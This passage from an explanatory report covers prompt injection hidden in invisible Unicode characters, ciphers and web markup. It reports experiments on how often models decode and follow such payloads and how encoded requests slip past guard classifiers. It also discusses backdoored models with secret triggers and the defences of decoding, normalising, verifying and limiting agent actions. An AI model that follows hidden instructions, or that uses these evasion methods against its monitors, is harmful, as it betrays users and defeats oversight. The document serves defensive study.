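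The hints mattered as much as the tool. With neither, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100%. Opus with the tool followed every tag-character instruction even when the hint only named the characters, so it must have worked out the rule itself. A sender can therefore communicate with a model without prior agreement by choosing a rule that is easy to guess.

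*Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examines the programming tool Windsurf. As far as the post's author can tell, one of the tool's models registers tag characters but can't yet interpret them as instructions. Other models it supports reliably can, so the same file may be harmless or dangerous depending on which model the programmer selects.

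A model that doesn't follow hidden instructions may still be able to decode them. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of the tag-character ones. Graves suspects a difference in tokenizers. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that OpenAI removes tag characters, which may be a simpler explanation. If OpenAI did so here, the payload never reached the model, and the near-zero rate doesn't measure its ability to decode tag characters.

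A model may also decode an instruction and decline to follow it. Opus complied with 32.0% of the politely worded instructions and 23.9% of those that began by ordering it to ignore everything else. Sonnet's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. The comparison is uneven because the aggressive instructions always came with the full decoding rule, while the polite figure seems to include cases with weaker hints or none. With equal hints, Opus's drop would probably be larger, and Sonnet's rise may be due to the hints.

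These results come from one independent researcher and cover models from only two companies, all since superseded. The automatic grading matched exact words and sometimes missed answers in long responses. Haiku's score on the control questions fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, which Graves attributes to the grading and not to lost knowledge. Most importantly, the high rates occurred only with decoding hints in the prompt, and a stranger who controls only a document can't put hints in the system prompt. Graves therefore uses the hinted results to measure what the models can do, and the unhinted ones to measure how susceptible they are without help.

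Even the rates without hints matter if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently 11% of the time, twenty emails would give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Running the decoder first

A defender could apply the third step by first running the model on the email with its tools disconnected from anything important, and looking for behaviour the user didn't ask for. This works badly when the model decodes the payload only occasionally. At a rate of 11%, with independent runs, the defender would miss the instruction in 89% of trial runs, and the model would then follow it in 11% of the real runs that came after. The attacker's success rate would fall only from 11% to 9.8%.

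The defender can do much better by giving the checking model hints that the attacker couldn't. He writes the system prompt, so he can list the invisible characters in the email, explain the common decoding rules and ask for any hidden text. With hints like these, some of the models Graves tested complied almost every time. The defender would have to choose the model carefully, since GPT-4o-mini rarely complied even with a tool. If he already knows the decoding rule, a short program is more reliable and won't follow any instructions it decodes.

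In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested decoding before inspection on a wider range of disguises. Their payloads were harmful requests from users, not instructions hidden in someone else's document. The protected model transcribed any text in an image and restated the request in plain language. A guard, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe requests, then judged the restatement. The researchers told the model to restate the request but never answer it, so that the decoding step wouldn't become a second target for attack. They tested five guards, eleven kinds of disguise and two models that accept images.

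Transcription helped most where a guard could not otherwise read the request. Four of the guards read only text, and their block rates for requests inside images rose by 69 to 84 percentage points on the first model. The fifth guard could already read images, and its block rate rose by 17 points. Transcription also made the guards block more harmless requests, by 9 points for one guard and 70 for another.

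Restating the request was less useful. The transcripts contained 79.6% of the original request's content words, but the plain-language restatements contained only 39.6%. All five guards blocked 16 to 24 points fewer harmful requests when they received the restatement instead of the raw transcript. A model asked for the plain meaning of a text writes a new text, which may omit the words that would have led the guard to block the request, whereas a Base64 decoder reverses the encoding exactly.

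Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use whichever of the eleven disguises works. On the first model, at least one disguise succeeded for 89% of the harmful requests with no guard, 66% with the best guard alone, and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. On the second model, the figures were 94% with no guard, 82% with the best guard alone, and 70% with the best combination. Averaging over single disguises makes the defence look about four times as good, because different disguises succeed with different requests.

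Checking the undecoded text as well as the restatement reduced the attacker's success rate to between 43% and 69%. But with most guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. Those requests came from a difficult test set, and the two models refused 26% and 60% of them without a guard, so the system would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests.

The third step holds up under this test in a weaker form. A defender can learn something by decoding the payload first, but should keep the original alongside the decoded version. The defender also needs a suitable standard for judging the result. A guard that looks for dangerous requests might read "reply in French" correctly and still pass it, even though the model shouldn't take that instruction from a stranger's email.

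### A guard weaker than the model

Guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would be slow and expensive. The model may therefore be able to decode a payload that the guard cannot. This objection also concerns the third step, because the defender controls the model that decodes the payload but first screens the payload with a weaker one.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, point out that a guard can miss an encoded request in two ways. It may fail to recover the content, or it may recover it and still return "safe". More training on verdicts could fix only the second fault. To tell the faults apart in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied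 it unchanged to the same requests under 19 encodings. If the probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests, the guard had presumably recovered some of the content.

After controls for request length and other confounds, the probe's readings indicated that one guard had recovered information from three of the 19 encodings and the other from four. Without those controls, a conventional significance test accepted the readings for 17 encodings on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard. The harmful requests differed in length from the harmless ones, and every encoding preserved that difference, so the probe could succeed by measuring length. It may also have recognised individual requests from its training. In one case, Llama Guard appeared to recognise 77 of 100 harmful requests in a Caesar cipher, but it blocked none of them, and its underlying language model could not decode the cipher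 at all.

Text interleaved with zero-width characters was among the encodings that survived. The guards blocked most of the harmful requests in this form. In about 8 in 100 on Llama Guard and 7 in 100 on WildGuard, however, the probe found the harmful content and the guard still returned "safe". Without the control for recognised requests, the estimates would have been 17 and 23. For the true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100, and the probe couldn't establish whether either had decoded anything. Zhang and colleagues report these cases as unmeasured, because a simple probe could have missed a more complicated representation.

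Guards of similar size can also differ greatly on the same disguise, so an inspector can't predict a guard's results from its size. When the requests were written in full-width letters, wider versions of ordinary ones, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 and WildGuard blocked none. The study covered only two guards and one set of English requests, so it doesn't establish a general rate. The probe shows only that the content was present in the activations, not that the guard could have used it in its verdict. Still, a missed payload doesn't prove that the guard failed to decode it.

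A theoretical result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) suggests that better training can't entirely remove a weaker filter's disadvantage. The result assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't use the model's internals. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Under these assumptions, there are models for which someone can produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The sender and the model need no shared secret, because the model does more computation than the filter has time for.

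The theorem proves only that such models exist, and the researchers concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that an outside filter should work whatever the model's internals are, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to anyone who promises a universal filter. A defender with one particular model has less reason to worry, but still can't dismiss the result as a curiosity. According to Zhang and colleagues, other researchers have since exploited the same difference in computing power against four production systems and fourteen open guards.

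In a later, peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering takes computing resources comparable to the model's own, together with access to its internals. The third step of the argument can therefore hold for a defender who is willing to run something like the full model a second time. But Ball and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that if the filter is as powerful as the model, someone has to make sure the filter itself is trustworthy. A checking model that decodes an instruction might also follow it. The defender can limit the damage by letting the checking model return only "block" or "pass", although a payload could still be written to make it return "pass".

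### Rules in the input and tools after the check

A sender can include a decoding rule in the input instead of relying on one the model already has. For example, he can write "read the first letter of each word" above a sentence about his mother's travels. The second step still holds, because the defender's model has to apply the rule even though the attacker supplied it. An inspector can read the rule too, and may well find it more suspicious than the sentence.

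The third step is harder if the rule is a complicated program. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies a classical theorem about computation to filtering: no general procedure can determine from the text of every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They argue that the problem remains hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests. For inputs that contain such instructions, they write, only running the model can determine the outcome. They treat this as a limit on filtering and instead recommend security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A defender who follows the third step and runs the program anyway has to decide how long to let it run before rejecting the input.

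The rule and the payload may also arrive separately, for instance in Monday's email and Tuesday's spreadsheet. A check that examines each on its own has only one of the two pieces that the model may later have together in its prompt. The defender can still decode first if he gives the check everything the model will have, including earlier messages.

With a code tool, a model can decode a payload after the last check on the input. When Graves's models complied with the help of the tool, their responses typically contained explicit decoding code. An input filter would have run before any decoded instruction existed, so it could only have detected the invisible characters or decoded them itself. This is an objection to the word "first" in the third step, but not to the second step, because the tool belongs to the defender, who can read both the code and its output. Unlike decoding inside the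 model, the tool gives the inspector the payload in plain text before the model takes its next step.

Graves suggests treating code that decodes invisible characters as suspicious. This rule seems reasonable for an assistant that answers trivia questions, but in a programming assistant it could flag people who work on text-processing software.

### Decoders with a secret

The objections so far leave the decoding in the defender's hands. Two other cases take it out of them.

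In the first case, the model passes a coded message to a person. Suppose a user gives a model a secret cipher and asks it to answer in that cipher. A filter that has the answer but not the key can't determine what the answer means, just as Willie couldn't tell whether JUOWRFOVNP meant MEETATNOON or MEETATFOUR. Glukhov and colleagues extend this to an impossibility result for filters on a model's outputs. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a user requests, and that the user may have decoding instructions that the filter lacks. They also require that a filter that blocks a text also block every disguised version the user can decode. Any output could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

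A more powerful filter wouldn't help, because it would still lack the user's rule. The first assumption may fail if the model makes mistakes when applying a cipher, but a code tool can correct them. The strict result doesn't cover a check that examines both the user's request and the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues claim no equivalent result for inputs. Here the second step fails because the final decoder is a person outside the defender's system. An instruction hidden for the model lacks this advantage unless it directs the model to send coded information to someone outside.

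In the second case, an attacker has trained the model. He could have taught it that "the neighbours are back" means "delete tomorrow's meeting", while leaving its behaviour otherwise normal. The model then plays Bob's part, with a codebook that Willie has never seen. The second step is true only in the sense that the defender owns the computer that does the decoding, which doesn't help him because he doesn't have the rule.

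A secret rule of this kind is a backdoor, which Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) describes as an unobtrusive bit of code that gives people with a secret key information or abilities they shouldn't have. Ball and colleagues prove a stronger version of their theorem for a model that shares a secret key with an attacker. Instead of time-lock puzzles, this proof needs only one-way functions, on which ordinary encryption and the steganography of Hopper and colleagues also depend. It shows that no filter with a practical running time can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

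They acknowledge that such collusion may be uncommon at present. A defender can make it less likely by choosing carefully where he gets his model, but not by inspecting emails. He can still run the model and watch what it tries to do. If a sentence about the neighbours makes it try to delete a meeting that the user never mentioned, he has a reason to stop it, even if he never finds the codebook.

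## What each kind of hiding demands of an inspection layer

Whoever sets up an inspection layer has to decide in advance how it will handle strings it can decode, strings it can't, and inputs with nothing unusual in them.

| What the check finds | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A payload in a public encoding | Decode it and scan every layer, up to a limit | Computing time; blocked files that exceed the limit |
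| Content nobody can read without a key | Obtain the key, or block the content or keep it from the model | Lost encrypted files that were harmless |
| No signal in this view | Inspect another view, normalise, validate the meaning, or drop data the task doesn't need | Extra work on every innocent input, and sometimes damage to it |

### Decoding before scanning

Suppose an email contains VFVWRlZDQkJWQ0JPVDA5Tw==, which is MEET AT NOON encoded twice in Base64. A program looks for strings that match an encoding it knows and decodes them. It keeps a result if it is too orderly to be an accident, and a string this long almost never decodes from Base64 to readable text by chance. It scans that result for instructions and then for further encodings, so here it decodes twice. It also scans the original email, because the text around the string may show what the string is for.

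Without a limit, a sender could keep this program busy almost indefinitely. If an archive holds ten archives, each of which holds ten more, there are a million files at the sixth level. Stopping at the third level leaves a thousand, but a depth limit doesn't stop a single small file from decompressing into an enormous one. *Content Filtering* (2025), a section of the New Zealand government's information security manual from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, therefore suggests quotas on the resources a filter may use while it unpacks a file. If a file exceeds its quota, the filter stops, blocks the file and alerts an administrator. If the filter passed the file instead, a sender could evade inspection by exceeding the quota.

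Ordinary mail can contain many nested layers. When someone forwards an email with a ZIP file of Word documents attached, the new email contains the original, which contains the ZIP file, which contains the documents. Each document is itself a compressed archive that may contain pictures. A limit of three layers would block such a message, so an operator should find out how deeply legitimate mail is nested before setting the limit.

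### Content that nobody can read

An inspector can't decode a message protected by a sound cipher without the key, so the next step is to find out whether anyone in the organisation holds it. GCSB recommends that agencies decrypt and inspect encrypted content, but tells them to weigh this against privacy rules and any need for end-to-end encryption. If the content passes the outer filter and a program decrypts it later, it should go through all the same filters then. If a filter can't inspect a file, GCSB advises blocking it and generating an alert. Anything a filter identifies as suspicious must stay blocked or in quarantine until a trusted source other than the originator approves it.

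In a chat assistant, a milder response is to give the user the file but leave it out of the prompt. The user loses little, because a model without the key couldn't have summarised the file anyway. The file must also be out of reach of the model's tools. If the model can open the attachment folder and run code, and a later email contains the key, it can decode the file after the last check.

Either response will affect harmless content. Some employers send payslips as password-protected files, and digital signatures, checksums and tracking numbers all look random. A rule against random-looking strings would block signed email, which is often safer than unsigned email. GCSB instead recommends that filters verify signatures and drop or quarantine content that fails. A valid signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have written something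 harmful. GCSB also recommends a process for exceptions, since there will be legitimate reasons to let some blocked files through.

### Looking at a second view

A check may find no signal because the payload is in a view that the check doesn't receive. An operator can test for this by comparing two views of the same file. One program renders the page as a picture and reads the words from it, while another extracts the text directly from the file. A person can't see the words that appear only in the extracted text, such as the hidden line in the job applicant's CV. The extractor missed any words that appear only in the picture, such as "reply in French" written across a photograph.

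Rendering every page takes much more computation than extracting its text, and the program that reads words from pictures makes mistakes, which will show up as differences between the views. Other differences have innocent causes, such as the picture descriptions that web pages contain for blind readers, or spreadsheet columns that their owners hid to save space. A difference is therefore a reason to look at the passage more closely, but not enough to reject the file.

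Adding views doesn't help if the payload isn't readable in any of them. Sinha and Chavan found that text classifiers caught a payload that was readable in one of the inspected views but missed one that was readable in none. Format and validity checks did catch the second payload.

### Destroying a payload without finding it

An inspector can also stop a payload without detecting it. Willie can't tell the encrypted closings of Alice's 96 letters from innocent ones, but if he retypes every letter and picks "Love" or "Yours" by coin toss, Bob receives 96 random bits unrelated to her message. Willie can do this without knowing how she usually signs.

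The interference has to be thorough. If Willie changes each closing with probability q, then by a standard result of Shannon's information theory Bob can reliably receive at most this many bits per letter:

1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q × log2(q) − (1−q) × log2(1−q)

A coin toss changes the closing half the time, so q is 0.5, H(q) is 1 and nothing gets through. If Willie changes only one closing in ten, H(q) is 0.47 and Bob can still receive up to 0.53 bits per letter. Alice could add redundancy that lets Bob correct the errors and send her 96 bits in roughly 180 letters instead of 96.

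*Trends in Steganography*, a review article, says there is "no miracle solution" to the abuse of steganography. The only options it offers are to search meticulously for places that could hold a payload or to alter the carrier in ways that people don't perceive. One of its examples is Duqu, a computer worm discovered in 2011, which hid stolen information in innocent-looking pictures that crossed the network as ordinary files. A gateway that rebuilt every outgoing picture could have damaged these payloads even before Duqu was discovered.

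For text, the equivalent is normalisation. A common form called NFKC replaces variants of a character with a standard one, so full-width letters become ordinary letters. This would have helped WildGuard, which blocked none of the harmful requests written in full-width letters. But NFKC also turns 10² into 102, which is a serious error in a physics paper. It doesn't change a Cyrillic а, because that is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin a. It doesn't delete zero-width characters either, so operators usually add a separate step to remove them.

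Deleting every invisible character damages some emoji and text in some scripts. Graves recommends filtering only the specific patterns that hidden encodings use. A narrow filter does less damage but misses patterns that its designer didn't foresee. The choice therefore depends on who writes to the system. A company whose mail is all in English can delete more invisible characters than a company with customers in Sri Lanka.

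Normalisation also invalidates digital signatures, because it changes the bytes the sender signed. A system can avoid this by verifying the signature first, normalising a copy for the model and keeping the original. It should also record what the normaliser removed. If it removed 200 invisible characters from a short English email, someone probably put a payload there, so the sender's next email deserves more attention.

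### Transform, then verify

Defence and intelligence organisations apply a similar method to whole files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre developed a standard design for importing information from an untrusted source without importing malware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a vendor's page, describes the approach as "transform and verify". Software converts the file, and a configurable chip checks the result before it enters the protected network. Everfox, another vendor, lists the steps in more detail in its brochure *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024). The system turns complex data into simple types, verifies their structure, verifies that they are valid for the program that will use them, and does the same for any embedded data.

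The order matters because the converter has to parse the complicated original, and a malicious file might take control of the converter by exploiting a bug in it. The verifier therefore treats the converter's output as untrusted. It can be much simpler than the converter because it only has to parse the simple format. For example, a picture 100 pixels wide and 50 high, stored as three colour values per pixel, has exactly 15,000 values, each from 0 to 255. The verifier can check this and reject any file that doesn't match. A comment or a second picture in the original file disappears in the conversion, so nobody has to find out whether it contained a payload.

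A payload in the last binary digits of the colour values can survive, because every value from 0 to 255 is valid. The words "reply in French" written across the picture can survive too. Transformation removes only what the new format cannot represent, and verification confirms only that the result is a valid picture, which may still contain messages. The converter could blur the picture or randomise the last digits, but removing the words would require a way to distinguish them from what the user wanted to see.

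Conversion can make things worse when the target is a language model. One of GCSB's examples, converting a PDF to plain text, is a good defence against malicious code because plain text can't run. But it also turns white text on a white page into ordinary words, removing the colours that showed it was hidden. Another of GCSB's examples, converting a PowerPoint presentation to pictures, suits this case better because the pictures contain only what a person would see on the slides. An assistant would then have to read the words from the pictures, which takes more computation and introduces some errors. GCSB notes that formats such as XML gain nothing from conversion.

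Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will introduce new ones over time. The new guidance treats protection as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust. The introduction to NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk.

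### Checking what data mean

Numbers are the simplest case of content that must be kept. Suppose someone uploads a file with a thermometer reading for every minute of the day. The checks GCSB lists include whether numeric fields contain only numbers, whether content has an acceptable length, and whether values fall within an expected range. A reading of 21.37 degrees passes all of these.

Semantic validation goes further by checking that data match their description and that the task requires them. The inspector could compare each reading with those before and after it, or with a second thermometer in the same room. A jump from 21.37 to 35.02 and back within two minutes would be suspicious even if both values were in range. But 21.37 and 21.34 are equally believable, so these comparisons can't check the last digit. A digit with ten possible values holds up to 3.3 bits, so 29 readings, or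 about half an hour of data, can hold the 96 bits of MEET AT NOON.

The inspector can use the task to decide whether to keep the last digit. If the user wants to know whether the room was warm enough, the system can round every reading to a whole degree, which removes any payload in the decimals. If the user wants to calibrate the thermometer, the decimals have to stay because the task depends on them. Sinha and Chavan recommend making this decision early, with a parser that checks whether the task requires the numeric data before any program decodes or summarises them for the model. They describe checks for a single format as point fixes, which a different carrier might avoid.

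These checks need separate rules for each kind of data, and someone who knows what the data should look like. The rules may also reject genuine readings from a faulty sensor, which could be what the user wanted to find. Dropping data is easier in a system with one fixed purpose. A program that only extracts meeting times from emails can discard everything except the sender, the date and the text. The data a general assistant needs depends on what the user asks, and the next request may need something it has already dropped.

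### A test on web pages

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much cleaning helps a language model that answers questions from web pages. Their systems used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds the best ones to the prompt. The collection had 6,200 pages in the style of social media, and each page with an injected instruction had a counterpart without one. The instructions were in five places:

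- text that the page's code hides
- text positioned off the screen
- alternative text, which describes pictures
- ARIA labels, which describe parts of a page to screen-reader software
- zero-width characters

Guo and Wei tested sanitisation, which removed or neutralised hidden markup, and normalisation, which applied NFKC and removed invisible characters. A third setting, "all defences", combined the two and made the model rewrite any sentence of its answer that didn't cite a retrieved passage. In every setting, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model followed an injected instruction. Its last two rows come from a separate test on 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, first with the original instructions and then with instructions testers adapted.

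| Test | No defence | Normalisation | Sanitisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 29.3 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Alternative text | 27.8 | 27.0 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 7.8 | 23.0 | 4.2 |
| Average of the five | 24.9 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Real pages, original instructions | 22.7 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
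| Real pages, adapted instructions | 28.9 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 5.4 |

Each cleaning method worked almost only on the hiding places it was designed for. Sanitisation had practically no effect on zero-width characters, and normalisation had practically none on hidden markup. Neither had much effect on ARIA labels, presumably because the sanitiser leaves them in place for people who use screen readers.

If the two together did as well in each place as the better one did alone, the average would be about 10%. With all defences it was 4.7%, so the citation rule probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. That rule acts on the answer and doesn't depend on finding the payload in the input.

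The cleaning added little delay. Without defences, a typical question took 1,005 milliseconds. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds, or 3.1%, and normalisation added 5, or less than 0.5%. For the slowest 5% of questions, which took at least 2,080 milliseconds without defences, sanitisation added about 154 milliseconds and normalisation about 10. Guo and Wei give no total for all defences together, and the citation rule must take extra time whenever the model has to rewrite a sentence. Together, sanitisation and normalisation reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

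The four models in the study, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, are small or old by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to newer ones. An automatic detector decided whether a model had followed an instruction, but relabelling a sample by hand changed the averages by at most 0.8 points and left the order of the defences the same. Guo and Wei left testing against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work, so the adapted instructions are a weaker test than they may seem, and the 5.4% is not an upper limit.

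Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were visible instructions in the body of a page. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside computer code, where normalisation can miss them. In the remaining 20%, the injected task resembled what the user had asked for. Most of these attacks were in content that must be kept, because a cleaner can't delete the body of a page, and even a small change to a character can break a program.

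### False alarms in a million inputs

To catch visible instructions, the operator needs a detector that classifies the text itself, and such a detector will sometimes flag innocent text. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of which have payloads, and the detector catches 95% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent inputs, so only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or less than one in a hundred. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it raises only about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms are true.

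If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the first detector creates about 336 hours of work and the second about six and a half. A reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully. With either detector, five payloads get through even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

The operator could send the first detector's alarms to a second one with the same error rates. If their errors were independent, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Two text classifiers that read the same view probably won't err independently, because both are likely to misclassify an email that discusses prompt injection. A second check on a different view is more likely to make different mistakes.

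Confirming that a detector is this accurate also takes a lot of data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a test on 10,000 innocent inputs produces one false alarm on average, and often none. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 innocent inputs with no false alarms.

Niels Provos and Peter Honeyman met this problem when they searched pictures on the internet for hidden messages. Newspapers had reported that terrorists were using such pictures to communicate. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (2002) describes running a statistical detector on two million images from eBay auctions, which flagged about 1% of them. Provos and Honeyman then used a dictionary attack, which tries a long list of likely passwords, to look for messages in the flagged images and found none.

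Some of the pictures may still have contained hidden messages, because the search would have missed anyone who chose a strong password or used a hiding method the detector didn't cover. *Trends in Steganography* mentions a Russian spy ring, exposed in 2010, that used digital pictures to send classified information to Moscow. But 20,000 alarms without one confirmed message suggest that hidden messages were very rare among eBay pictures, and that nearly all the alarms were false.

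False alarms matter less when the response is mild. If the system blocks every flagged email, a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 9,999 innocent messages. If it only stops the assistant from sending replies while the assistant reads those emails, their senders may never notice. Normalisation doesn't require an alarm, because the system applies it to everything.

### Limiting what an input can cause

The five payloads the detector missed will reach the model, and the harm they do depends on what the model can do after reading them. David C's article for the NCSC recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit the system's actions, instead of only trying to keep malicious content away from the model. Ordinary software can enforce these limits on every input, whether or not anyone notices the payload.

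Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an AI agent should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can see the user's calendar should not also send messages or delete meetings on its own. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the actions, or the system should have another reliable way to validate them.

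To apply this, a developer has to know where untrusted text can go. The NCSC's new guidance also starts with understanding which data flows an organisation needs, according to Digital Watch. An email that looks harmless when it arrives may end up in the assistant's notes, where another session with more permissions reads it a week later. The developer can label the notes as untrusted so that the same limits apply when they are read.

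Approval works only if the person knows what they are approving. The program that carries out the action should write the approval request, for example "Delete: Dentist, Tuesday 10:00". If the model writes it, a payload could influence the wording, and the user might agree to "tidy up the calendar". GCSB's rule that the originator can't release its own suspicious data also applies here. A statement in an email that the user has already agreed is no evidence that they did.

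These limits also have drawbacks for users. An assistant that can't send email is less useful, and one that asks for permission fifty times a day will teach its user to click "yes" without reading. It makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo. The assistant can move an email to another folder without asking if the system keeps a record and the user can reverse the move, but it should ask before sending the email to a stranger, because that can't be reversed.

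Restricting a model's actions gives little protection when the attacker only wants to change its answer. The job applicant with hidden text in his CV wants a better score, so he doesn't need the model to send or delete anything. The recruiter can limit the effect by reading every CV and using the scores only to decide the order.
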